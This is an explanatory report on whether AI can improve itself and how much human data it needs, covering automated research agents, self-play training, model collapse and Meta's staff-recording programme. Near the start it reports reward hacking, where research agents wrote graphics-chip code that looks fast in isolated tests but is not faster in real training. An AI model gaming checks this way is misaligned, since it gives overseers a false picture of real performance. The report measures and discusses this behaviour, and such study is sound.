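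In the main run, the system tried 99 rewrites over eight days and accepted seven. The table compares the first and last agents with the one Weco's staff had developed over two years.

| Agent | Grade on the tasks used for selection | Rate of reward hacking on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.703 | 55% |
| Final agent | 0.778 | 32% |
| Weco's own agent | 0.749 | 39% |

Reward hacking here means writing code for graphics chips that looks fast in an isolated test but doesn't deliver the same speedup when used to train a real model. The final agent also matched or beat Weco's own agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. But the weather benchmark had only one task, which each agent attempted three times.

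Some of the changes are easy to understand. The starting agent kept refining whichever solution had the best score, while the final agent switched between five strategies and regularly tried a new one on its best solution. The final agent also worked from short summaries instead of its full history, which made its prompts 7 to about 50 times shorter. It had a rule for avoiding lucky high scores too, but the rule never affected which solution it chose.

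AIDE² made research more efficient, but it didn't make any language model learn from less data, because people chose the models, tasks, budgets and rule for accepting rewrites and kept them fixed. There was also no sign that improvements came faster as the run went on. The system accepted two rewrites in the first 6 steps and five more in the next 79.

### Changing the weights and the learning rule

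Self-adapting language models, known as SEAL, come closer to learning how to learn. According to Zhou and colleagues, a SEAL model writes its own training material, or instructions for its own update, and then trains on it. If the updated model does better on a task, the system rewards the model for what it wrote. The model thus learns to write more effective training material and instructions.

If a model's notes help it learn more from the same document, it has become more sample-efficient with human text. But people still choose the tasks and how the model is trained on the notes. A higher score could also mean that the model has learned to write notes suited to one kind of test. To rule this out, researchers would have to test the model on unfamiliar kinds of documents and questions.

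The best evidence that a machine can find a better learning rule comes from reinforcement learning. Such a rule determines how an agent changes after it acts and receives rewards, and people have usually designed these rules by hand. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues used an outer loop to search for a rule using only toy environments. Agents that used the rule could then learn complex Atari games, though their reported performance was only "non-trivial".

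In a larger project at Google DeepMind, published in *Nature* and described on the project page *disco rl* (2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues produced a rule that beat the hand-designed ones. *GREMLIN* (2026), a follow-up experiment, explains the method. The rule is a neural network called a teacher. It reads an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs the action probabilities and predictions that the agent should have had, which the agent then trains towards. The outer loop trains the teacher on the experience of many agents across many games.

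The teacher also learned for itself what agents should predict. Oh and colleagues found that these predictions identified important events a moderate time before they happened, such as large rewards and changes in how uncertain the agent would be about its next action.

*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the *Nature* paper, reports that Disco57, a rule discovered on Atari games, scored 13.86 on Atari, more than any earlier hand-designed rule. The score is the average of the middle half of the results, and researchers usually scale Atari scores so that a human player gets 1. The rule also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, three benchmarks that played no part in its discovery. Disco103, discovered on a more varied set of 103 games, was stronger still.

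These results support Davidson's view that learning algorithms transfer, since the rule trained new agents on unfamiliar games. However, games resemble each other much more than they resemble a hospital pharmacy. The headline figure is also a score after training, so it doesn't measure how much practice the agents needed. And because the agents learned from their own play, we can't tell from this figure whether such a rule would help a language model learn from fewer documents.

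People designed the games, the rewards and the outer loop that searched for a learning rule. The outer loop didn't use the rule it discovered to improve its own search, so the experiment shows that a system can learn how to learn, but it doesn't show recursive self-improvement.

The stronger results from more varied games also suggest that finding a good learning rule may require a lot of human-made material, even if the resulting learner needs little. Reed made a similar point about needing varied real problems to test a learning algorithm. *GREMLIN* tries to reduce this need by replacing the human-designed games with sixteen randomly generated neural networks that serve as artificial environments. It tests new agents on those sixteen and on six separate human-designed games. Good results on the human-designed games would mean that an outer loop could use environments nobody had designed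 by hand to learn something general about learning.

### Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

A system can become better at learning without becoming better at producing its successor. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) of Google DeepMind proposes a test. A system shows "positive recursive gain" if it helps build a successor that can take a next step of similar size with less work, or a larger step with the same work and information. Sunehag reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a chain of systems in which this keeps happening while the evaluator and the way of counting work stay the same.

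Suppose a system runs 1,000 experiments to cut a model's error rate by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. Its successor must then cut the rate by another tenth, to 16.2%. If this takes 800 experiments, there has been a recursive gain. If it takes 1,500, improvement has become harder, though the successor may be better at everything else. Repeating the step from 20% to 18% wouldn't test for a recursive gain, because the successor might already know how to do it.

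Srikanth and colleagues ran a test of this kind on AIDE². In the main run, Weco's own agent had done all the rewriting, and the improved agents had done none. For the test, they took the best agent from the first 50 steps and had it do the rewriting instead. They compared it with Weco's agent. Both started from the same code and made 50 attempts in each of three runs.

The average final grades were almost equal, at 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for Weco's. The discovered agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, while Weco's needed about 40. This could be a sign of recursive gain, but three runs are too few to tell, and more would have been too expensive. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. An agent's results also vary by chance between attempts, and one lucky grade can make the system accept a bad rewrite and build on it.

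The evidence from robots is no stronger. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for recursion. What a system keeps from earlier improvements must make its next revision better, and the component that revises the learning procedure must use what it has gained to help produce its own next improvement. They found studies in which robots behaved better, learned later tasks more easily or improved their learning procedures, but none that isolated a gain due to recursion. Such experiments are harder with robots because each trial takes time and causes wear, and restoring old software doesn't repair physical damage such as a broken gripper.

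AI progress could also speed up without passing Sunehag's test. Suppose one improvement takes 1,000 hours of human work and 1,000 hours of machine work, and the next takes 500 human hours and 5,000 machine hours. If people can supply 100 hours a day and machines 1,000, working at the same time, the first improvement takes ten days and the second takes five. The second takes half as long even though the total work has risen from 2,000 hours to 5,500. Sunehag therefore counts human and machine work separately.

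### When progress would speed itself up

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would accelerate even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. They measure algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of ability, so halving the computing power needed doubles efficiency.

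Their condition is that a 1% rise in efficiency must increase the rate of improvement by more than 1%. Suppose efficiency is 100 and rises by 10 a month, or 10%. When it reaches 101, it must rise by more than 10.1 a month for the percentage growth rate to increase. A rise of exactly 10.1 keeps growth at 10% a month, while a rise of 10.05 slows it to 9.95%, and growth will keep slowing if the relationship stays the same.

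Efficiency can affect the rate of improvement in two ways. Earlier discoveries can make later ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms can produce more capable AI systems that do more of the research. Economists measure such effects as elasticities, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The condition is:

direct effect + (effect of AI capability on the rate of improvement × effect of efficiency on AI capability) > 1

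In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect has been well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more research. Studies of past software and AI progress also put it below 1. Progress would therefore accelerate only if the second term contributed too.

To estimate whether current AI systems provide enough help, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into a product of three quantities:

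return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI capability > 1

They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and estimate the effect of efficiency on capability at 6.5, meaning that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. Since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7.

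There is almost no direct evidence on the size of this effect, so Cunningham and colleagues use a rough substitute. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. At 15% per point, productivity would have risen about ninefold.

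Cunningham and colleagues conclude that today's feedback loops are probably too weak to sustain an acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. A few variations on their calculation show that this conclusion is sensitive to the inputs.

| Change to the calculation | Gain per point | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 15% |
| Productivity only doubled, as some other technical workers report | 4% | 15% |
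| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 19% | 15% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 9% | 7% |

The last two changes would reverse the answer. The tenfold figure is one published estimate of yearly progress across all stages of AI development. But it would have less effect if research effort has also been growing faster than threefold, as some evidence suggests. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

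Correcting other errors would make the estimated loop weaker. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. The estimate also describes how much AI helps people with their work, but research depends on experiments as well, so total research effort would rise by less.

### What the laboratories report about automated research

The companies that train the most advanced models also produce most of the evidence on how much research those models do. Cunningham and colleagues collected the figures below, except for the one on merged code, which comes from Chen and colleagues.

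| Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of merged code in May 2026 | Anthropic | Who wrote the code that the company accepted |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | Volume of code |
| Staff were about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Staff members' own estimates |
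| Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers on 64% of research decisions in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025 | Anthropic | Quality of choices about what to do next |
| Technical workers were 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI | METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems | Workers' own estimates |

None of these figures measures how fast models improve. Lines of code are an especially poor guide, since an engineer with an AI assistant can add code that a more careful engineer would leave out. The comparison of research decisions is more relevant, because choosing what to work on is often described as the main thing people still do better than AI. But the comparison is a company's assessment of its own model, and choosing well in a single case is easier than running a research programme.

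Workers' estimates can also be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by METR in which AI tools made experienced open-source programmers less productive. Those tools were much weaker than today's, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

Tests of research ability give mixed results. Recent models generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. Srikanth and colleagues report a similar gap between planning research and doing it. In some studies, reviewers judged research ideas from language models more novel than those from human experts, but the advantage shrank once researchers carried out the ideas.

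Faster coding may also do little if researchers are waiting for computing power. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An AI system that writes a hundred times as many experiments can't run them all unless the company has enough chips. Better systems might choose experiments more wisely, but nobody knows how much this could make up for a lack of computing power.

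### Improvement that stays narrow

Even if AI research began to accelerate itself, AI systems might not get better at learning other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. An AI system could become very good at making training code run faster and still be no better at learning how a particular office handles invoices. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, because a computer can quickly check whether code runs faster.

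A narrow acceleration could also be temporary. If software already uses a chip at 50% of its theoretical efficiency, AI can at most double that. If training has two essential stages and AI speeds up only one, the other eventually determines the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a time and then slows.

A spurt of progress might still be enough to change the demand for human data. One suggestion is that a narrow system, while trying to improve its benchmark scores, might discover an algorithm that needs very little data and lets models keep learning during use. Such a discovery could turn narrow progress into broad progress, and would be the kind of breakthrough that Davidson expects. AIDE² searched for better research agents rather than better learning rules, and the DeepMind project searched for learning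 rules only for agents in games. A stronger test of claim 1 would have AI research agents look for a new way to train language models, and would then measure how much human data those models needed in an unfamiliar field.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that would increase the demand for data. More capable AI earns more money, the money pays for more data, and the data makes the AI more capable. This loop could help accelerate AI progress even if AI systems never found a better learning algorithm. Its strength depends on how much each extra dollar spent on data improves capability, which is hard to estimate because AI companies publish almost nothing about their spending on data.

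## Whether machine-made data can replace human data

An AI company that earns more can buy more data from people, but it has less reason to if its systems can generate the data they lack. Board games are the clearest example of systems doing this.

### Learning a game without human examples

AlphaGo, the first program to beat a world champion at Go, learned from millions of moves by human experts and then from playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. According to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), it started with random moves and reached superhuman strength after a couple of days and five million games against itself. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a champion.

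Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with AlphaZero. Its neural network reads a position and outputs a probability *p* for each move and a prediction *v* of the result. A search uses these outputs to explore how the game might continue, and usually finds better moves than the network would pick alone. When the game ends, the rules give the result *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, training reduces:

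(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π · log *p*

Here π is how strongly the search favoured each move, and the sum runs over all the moves. The first part teaches the network to predict who will win, and the rest teaches it to choose moves as the search does. A better network then makes the next search stronger.

In 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest. It also discovered the 12 most common human openings on its own, so an archive of human games would probably have added little. But AlphaZero used a lot of computing power to make its own data, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games.

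The method works because the rules are fixed, the score is exact, and the program can play as many games as its computing power allows. People supplied the rules, but they fit on a page or two. Few other fields meet all three conditions.

| Field | Fixed rules | Exact score | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code and mathematics | Yes | Often, from tests or proof checkers | Yes |
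| Law | Statutes change, and judges interpret them | A good argument can lose | Nobody can rerun the same trial |
| Medicine | Nobody has a complete model of the body | Recovery can take years and have other causes | Doctors can't try random treatments |
| Conversation | None | Often only the other person knows whether it helped | Simulated people may not react as real ones do |

### Training on tasks a computer can check

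A language model can make much of its own training data in code and mathematics because, much as in chess, a program can often check the results. The model writes a problem, attempts it several times and trains on the attempts that pass a check, such as running the code. It then repeats the process with a new problem.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built a system of this kind in which one model both sets and solves the problems. Each problem involves a program, an input and the program's output. The model is asked to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples. A computer checks the answers by running the programs, so nobody has to write an answer key. The only example Zhao and colleagues provided was a program that returns its input.

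The model also learns to set problems of the right difficulty. It earns no reward for setting a problem that it always or never solves, since there would be little to learn from it. For any other problem, the reward is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of attempts in which the model solves it. For example, a problem that it solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75.

This training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding version of Qwen2.5 on coding and maths tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Its maths score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though all the practice was on code. The overall average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best earlier model of the same size, which had trained on 57,000 curated maths problems.

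The "zero" in the name refers only to this last stage of training. Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, which their developers had already trained on huge amounts of human text and code. The developers report using about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 and up to 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. The gain also depended on the starting model. Among the coding models, it rose from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 with 14 billion. Llama 3.1, which began with much lower scores, gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on curated maths problems. Absolute Zero therefore shows that a model can get more out of the human data it has already learned from, but does not show that the model could have made these gains without that data.

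### Why improvement stalls when a model can't judge its own work

Such training relies on checking an answer often being easier than finding one, a point Davidson makes about the human-quality ceiling. Researchers call this the generation–verification gap. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gap's size varies by field. It is typically large in mathematics and very small in correcting grammar, where spotting a mistake is most of the work. In healthcare it may even be negative, because judging advice can be harder than giving it.

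A simple calculation shows why the gap matters. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability *q*, and a checker accepts a share *a* of the correct answers and a share *b* of the wrong ones. The share of correct answers among those that the model then trains on is:

*qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*)

| Model's answers that are correct | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct share of the training data |
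|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90% | 10% | 86% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 40% | 50% | 70% | 32% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% |

With a good checker, the training data is much better than the model's usual work. If the checker can't tell right answers from wrong ones, the data is no better than usual, and if it accepts confident mistakes more often than correct answers, the data is worse. The last row describes a model that has improved until its only remaining mistakes are ones the checker misses. A fifth of its answers are still wrong, but more practice gives it no useful signal.

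A model that checks its own answers often has the same blind spots in both roles. R-Zero, a system that followed Absolute Zero, treats the model's most common answer as correct, so if 30% of the answers are right and 45% share one error, the model learns the error. *G-Zero* (2026) instead has the model write hints for itself, then trains it to prefer the answers it gave with a hint.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) compares these systems with one that also trains its judge. One model sets problems, another solves them, and a third scores the solutions. The table gives average scores for models with 4 billion parameters.

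| System | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks, such as creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

R-Zero and G-Zero got worse after two rounds. J-Zero with a fixed judge stopped improving after about three rounds. The full J-Zero system was still improving when the experiment ended after ten.

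To train the judge without human labels, Chu and colleagues used pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer should beat an answer from the model that only learned to set problems. In the other, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller tasks should beat one written in a single attempt. As a check on these assumptions, an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the answers. It rated the assembled answer higher in only 21% of comparisons in the first round, but in 70% to 80% later on. The pairs that included the solver's answer were more reliable at the start, so the judge always had some useful examples.

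J-Zero still relied on some human judgement. Its judge began as an existing scoring model, whose makers had used people and AI together to select examples of better and worse answers. The largest gain on open-ended tasks was on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that an AI model scores, so it may partly reflect what AI judges score highly. A test with human readers would give better evidence that the writing had improved.

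### Training on copies of copies

The best-known warning about machine-made data comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a series of language models, each mostly on text from the one before, and found that the models got worse with each generation. Nearly all of them tended to repeat phrases, according to Nature Asia's summary. In one test that began with text about medieval architecture, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits.

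This is called model collapse, and it begins with rare material. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 sentences, one of which mentions an unusual roof. A model learns the exact frequency of everything in the dataset and writes 1,000 new sentences, which become the only training data for the next model. The chance that none of them mentions the roof is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 37%. Once the roof has disappeared, no later model can learn about it from the data. The table shows how the risk grows, assuming every model learns the frequencies perfectly.

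| Mentions in the original 1,000 sentences | Chance of disappearing within 1 generation | Within 5 | Within 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | Under 0.1% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

Real models also make mistakes, which later models can copy and add to. But the example shows that a dataset can lose rare facts even if no sentence in it is false.

Gerstgrasser and co-authors replied in 2024 that collapse depends on throwing the old data away, and that developers can avoid it by keeping the original data and adding each new batch to it. In the roof example, the next model could then always learn from the original sentence. The random errors in the roof's estimated frequency would also stay limited. If each generation adds 1,000 sentences, the total variance of these errors (a measure of their spread) never exceeds about 65% of the variance that one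 round of replacement creates. Ten rounds of replacement create about ten times as much variance as one round.

Researchers now mostly disagree about when mixing real and synthetic data is safe. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that keeping data and replacing it can have sharply different results, but cites a proof that even keeping everything prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. By contrast, *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) lists studies in which mixing reduced collapse, prevented it, or improved the model.

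Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. Some papers use it for a decline that continues until the model is useless. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) applies it whenever a model does significantly worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data. Suppose adding a trillion machine-made tokens lowers a model's loss from 2.00 to 1.97, while a trillion human tokens would have lowered it to 1.90. The second definition could count this as collapse, even though the machine-made data improved the model.

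Researchers haven't yet settled how much human data is needed to prevent collapse. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studied diffusion models, which are often used to generate images. The models stayed stable when 90% of each round's training data was new, real data, but the experiment replaced the data every round, which developers don't have to do. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that small, fixed shares of real data aren't enough and that more human data is needed than earlier work implied.

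These results mostly concern unchecked output. Shumailov and colleagues thought training on AI output was possible but would require serious filtering. Absolute Zero's checker provides such a filter by marking which of the model's attempts are right. But a checker that accepts only correct answers can still let variety disappear, because a thousand versions of one easy problem would all pass. J-Zero therefore penalises the problem-setting model for writing near-duplicates.

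Model collapse is a strong reason to preserve the human data a self-improving system already has and to track which data is human, but it is a weaker reason to collect more. An old archive can preserve knowledge of medieval roofs indefinitely, but it can't supply information about later events.

### Whether a closed system can learn anything new

A theorem in information theory, the data processing inequality, seems to show that machine-made data is worthless. Let *W* be the world, *D* the data that a system has about it, and *S* anything that the system computes from *D* without further contact with the world. Then:

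I(*W*; *S*) ≤ I(*W*; *D*)

Here I(*X*; *Y*) is the amount of information *Y* contains about *X*. Suppose a system has read everything on the web up to Friday and writes a million pages about Saturday's football match. However capable the system is, those pages contain no more information about the score than the web did on Friday.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same reasoning seems to imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because its only input was a short description of the rules and the learning algorithm. The paper's answer is that classical information theory assumes unlimited computing power. For example, the product of two large prime numbers fully determines the primes, so by the classical measure anyone who knows the product already has all the information about them. But someone who needs the primes would still learn something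 from a computer that spent a year finding them.

Finzi and colleagues therefore define a quantity called epiplexity, which measures how much structure a learner with limited computing power can find in data. Of all the models that the learner could run, take the one that minimises:

length of the model + expected length of the data when the model is used to compress it

Epiplexity is the length of the model that stores the patterns a learner can find in data. The rest of the data still looks random to that learner. A file of random passwords has low epiplexity because it has no patterns for a model to store. The simple rules of Conway's Game of Life, a simulation on a grid, produce shapes that move and collide. A learner that can't compute every step can still learn how the shapes behave, so computation has created something for it to learn. Finzi and colleagues caution that high epiplexity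 doesn't guarantee that the structure will help with a particular task.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) tested how much networks can learn from computation alone. It started with two small networks with random weights. One writes short programs, and the other learns to predict their output. The reward favours programs that build on what the predicting network has recently been learning, because rewarding unpredictability alone would have encouraged random output.

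Neither network trained on natural data, though the team used some web text and DNA sequences to choose the training settings. The predicting network got steadily better at predicting human text, images and music with more computing power. This is the best evidence so far that some of what models learn from human data is not specific to humans. However, the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. A simpler method based on artificial grammars also did better on text and code but worse on images and sound.

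To explain the result, Cowsik and colleagues split the data term in the Chinchilla formula in two. In slightly different notation:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Fᵇ + C/Uᵍ

F is the amount of information about a particular world, such as its people, words and events. U is the amount of information about patterns that many worlds would share, such as repetition and nesting. Computation can increase U, but F grows only through contact with the world, so B/Fᵇ stays the same however long the two networks train.

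A system that runs experiments has such contact, so it isn't closed and the theorem doesn't limit what it can learn. Each yes-or-no result adds at most one bit of information, and on average only about 0.08 bits if the system was already 99% sure of the answer. A self-improving system would therefore learn most by testing what it is unsure about. Liu and colleagues expect a self-play system with a fixed source of information to run out of things to learn, so they also want such systems to seek outside information from documents or interactive environments.

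But outside information doesn't have to come from people. A telescope, a chemistry robot or a timer that measures how fast a program runs can supply it. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a self-improving system needs data from the world, but claim 4 is the stronger claim that people hold the data such a system most lacks.

### What machines can make and what people must supply

AI systems can also help select human data. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes Craw4LLM, which chooses web pages by how useful they are likely to be for training. It achieved over 95% of the performance of an ideal selection while visiting only 21% of the pages, so a system like this would still use human data but would skip most of it.

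The table orders kinds of data from those that depend least on people to those that depend most.

| Kind of data | What a machine can do for itself | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Games, proofs and coding exercises | Make and check almost unlimited examples | The rules and, for language models so far, the text they learned from first |
| New explanations of known facts | Rewrite, compare and combine existing text | The original facts, unless instruments can measure them |
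| How materials and machines behave | Run experiments and read sensors | Earlier results, which save time |
| Tacit skill, such as calming a frightened patient | Practise where mistakes are cheap | Demonstrations and corrections where mistakes are costly |
| Current events | Record the weather, traffic or computer activity | Accounts of what people decided, saw and meant |
| Preferences | Predict them from earlier choices | New choices and judgements that show whether the prediction was right |
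| Facts about particular people | Infer some of them from existing records | Their histories, symptoms, plans and private experiences |

Tacit skill is the least certain case. AlphaZero rediscovered chess openings that people had taken centuries to develop, so a robot with enough practice might rediscover much of what a carpenter knows. It would then need human demonstrations only if they cost less than the wood it would waste while practicing.

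The last three kinds of data also go out of date, whereas a checked proof stays correct. A patient's symptoms can change overnight, and someone who wanted short answers last year may want long ones now. A system that works with people would therefore need new data from them even if it learned as efficiently as a person, while a system that only proves theorems might need almost none.

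## Who gathers human data now, and what AI agents do when they need data

People still supply tacit skill, among other things, and in 2026 Meta tried to collect it by recording its own staff at work. Managers decided what to record, so this is evidence about Meta's incentives rather than about how AI agents choose data. The most detailed test of how agents choose data is PostTrainBench, where they have to train a small language model and can look for training data anywhere.

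### Meta's recordings of its staff

In April 2026 Meta began installing software called the Model Capability Initiative on the work computers of its US employees. According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the software recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and took occasional screenshots. The reason given in a memo was that Meta's models struggled with actions such as choosing from a dropdown menu or using keyboard shortcuts. A spokesperson said the company would use the recordings only to train models, not to assess anyone's performance.

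Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a larger aim in another memo. Agents would do most of the work while employees directed and corrected them, and the agents would "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene". Each correction would be new human data, so the supply would continue as long as people supervised the agents.

Meta could have bought recordings from contractors instead, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted what Davidson would call better data rather than more of it. In leaked audio from a staff meeting on 30 April, quoted by Common Dreams, he said that AI models learn "from watching really smart people do things". He added that Meta's employees were significantly more intelligent on average than the people it could hire through contractors, a remark the news site DIGIT also reports.

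The software collected more than its first description suggested. Paul and Sterling reported for Reuters in late May that it collected data from over 200 apps and websites. It also captured emails and messages that colleagues abroad sent to US staff. Some people working from home found that it used up their monthly internet allowance within days.

One employee analysed the software's log files and found they included code changes, web addresses and anything people copied and pasted. She concluded that Meta could use such data to build "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job". Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it was interested in how people use computers, not in what was on their screens.

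Those two purposes need different data. A model needs records of where people click to learn how to operate a dropdown menu, but to learn which option to choose, it also needs the content people were working from, such as an email the employee has just read. Bosworth's agents would have to make such choices, so Meta had a reason to want the content as well as the clicks, whatever it planned to do with these recordings.

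Meta declined to answer detailed questions about how much data it was collecting. If it recorded 10,000 people for 40 hours a week during the nine weeks before it paused the programme, it would have collected 3.6 million hours. That is six times the 600,000 hours that Davidson's plan would collect for a single job, though Meta's hours would cover many jobs.

### Why the recordings stopped

Staff objected immediately. When one asked how to opt out, Bosworth replied that nobody could on a work laptop, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. In May, flyers in several US offices called the programme an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and asked staff to sign a petition, The Next Web (2026) reported.

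More than 1,500 employees signed. Their concerns included privacy, data security and having no control over when the software recorded them, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*. Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for an exemption.

The timing made the programme harder to accept. Meta laid off 10% of its workforce in May and moved another 7,000 people to new projects on AI in the workplace. Some staff had to train AI models as their new job. The Star's *Zuckerberg says Meta made 'mistakes' in AI workforce shift* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg later promised to try to find them other roles.

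In June an employee filed a high-priority security report because anyone at Meta could open data the software had collected. Three employees confirmed the exposure to WIRED for *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. Paul and Singh reported that internal documents seen by Reuters listed private conversations and information about people's performance among the exposed data. Meta paused the programme on 22 June. It said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

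Bosworth told staff in early July that a review indicated no employee data had been used in AI training, according to Paul and Rozen, also writing for Reuters. He said employees would have to opt in if the programme restarted. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) still described the programme as suspended in mid-September. If Bosworth's statement covers everything the software recorded, Meta took on these problems without improving any of its models.

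The case is a warning for Davidson's plan to record a thousand people in every job. He worried that firms would refuse to share their data with an AI company. Meta didn't have to persuade another firm or reveal anything to a competitor, but its programme still lasted only two months. An outside company would need the consent of both the employer and its staff. However, the immediate cause of the pause was poor security, which a more careful company might avoid. An opt-in programme would show how many people are willing to take part, which the original couldn't.

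Later in 2026 Meta backed down over another source of data, the websites of Facebook and Instagram business account holders. It had announced new terms for these accounts that would have let it train AI models on content from those websites. After politicians in the US and UK criticised the terms, Meta removed the word "train", postponed the change several times and finally suspended it, according to Mediafax's *Schimbări controversate pentru Facebook și Instagram. Meta amână aplicarea noilor reguli*.

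### Buying expert work

AI companies can avoid some of these conflicts by paying people who agree to supply data. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to help teach its AI to build financial models, as part of Project Mercury. At that rate, 600,000 hours of data on one job would cost $90 million, and the same amount for each of 1,000 jobs would cost $90 billion. The real cost could be much lower, since most people earn less than bankers and could record work they already do.

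Other suppliers sell reinforcement learning environments, such as the exercises that Trajectory Labs builds to teach models to resist hidden instructions. These environments need less human time per training example than demonstrations do. If an expert spends ten hours building an exercise and a model attempts it 1,000 times, each attempt takes 36 seconds of the expert's time. The model generates most of the training data, but people are still needed to build each new kind of exercise.

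Alexandr Wang co-founded Scale AI, which built its business on data from contractors. In 2024 he said that for many of the abilities he wanted models to have, the biggest obstacle was a lack of data, because nobody had a store of valuable recordings of agents at work. Platformer reports that Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale in June 2025 and put Wang in charge of its superintelligence team. At that price, the whole company was worth about $29 billion. But Meta was also paying for Wang and for a share of Scale's future profits, so we can't infer from the deal how much it was willing to spend on data.

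Total spending is hard to measure for the same reason. Transformer's estimate of billions of dollars a year covers data that AI companies buy from outside. It wouldn't include the Model Capability Initiative, since Meta was already paying the people being recorded. Human data therefore costs these companies more than they pay suppliers.

### Agents with a model to train

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do part of the work of building a language model. A newly trained "base" model can continue a text but is bad at following instructions. Developers fix this with further training, called post-training. In the test, each agent had to post-train a small base model to do well on one benchmark.

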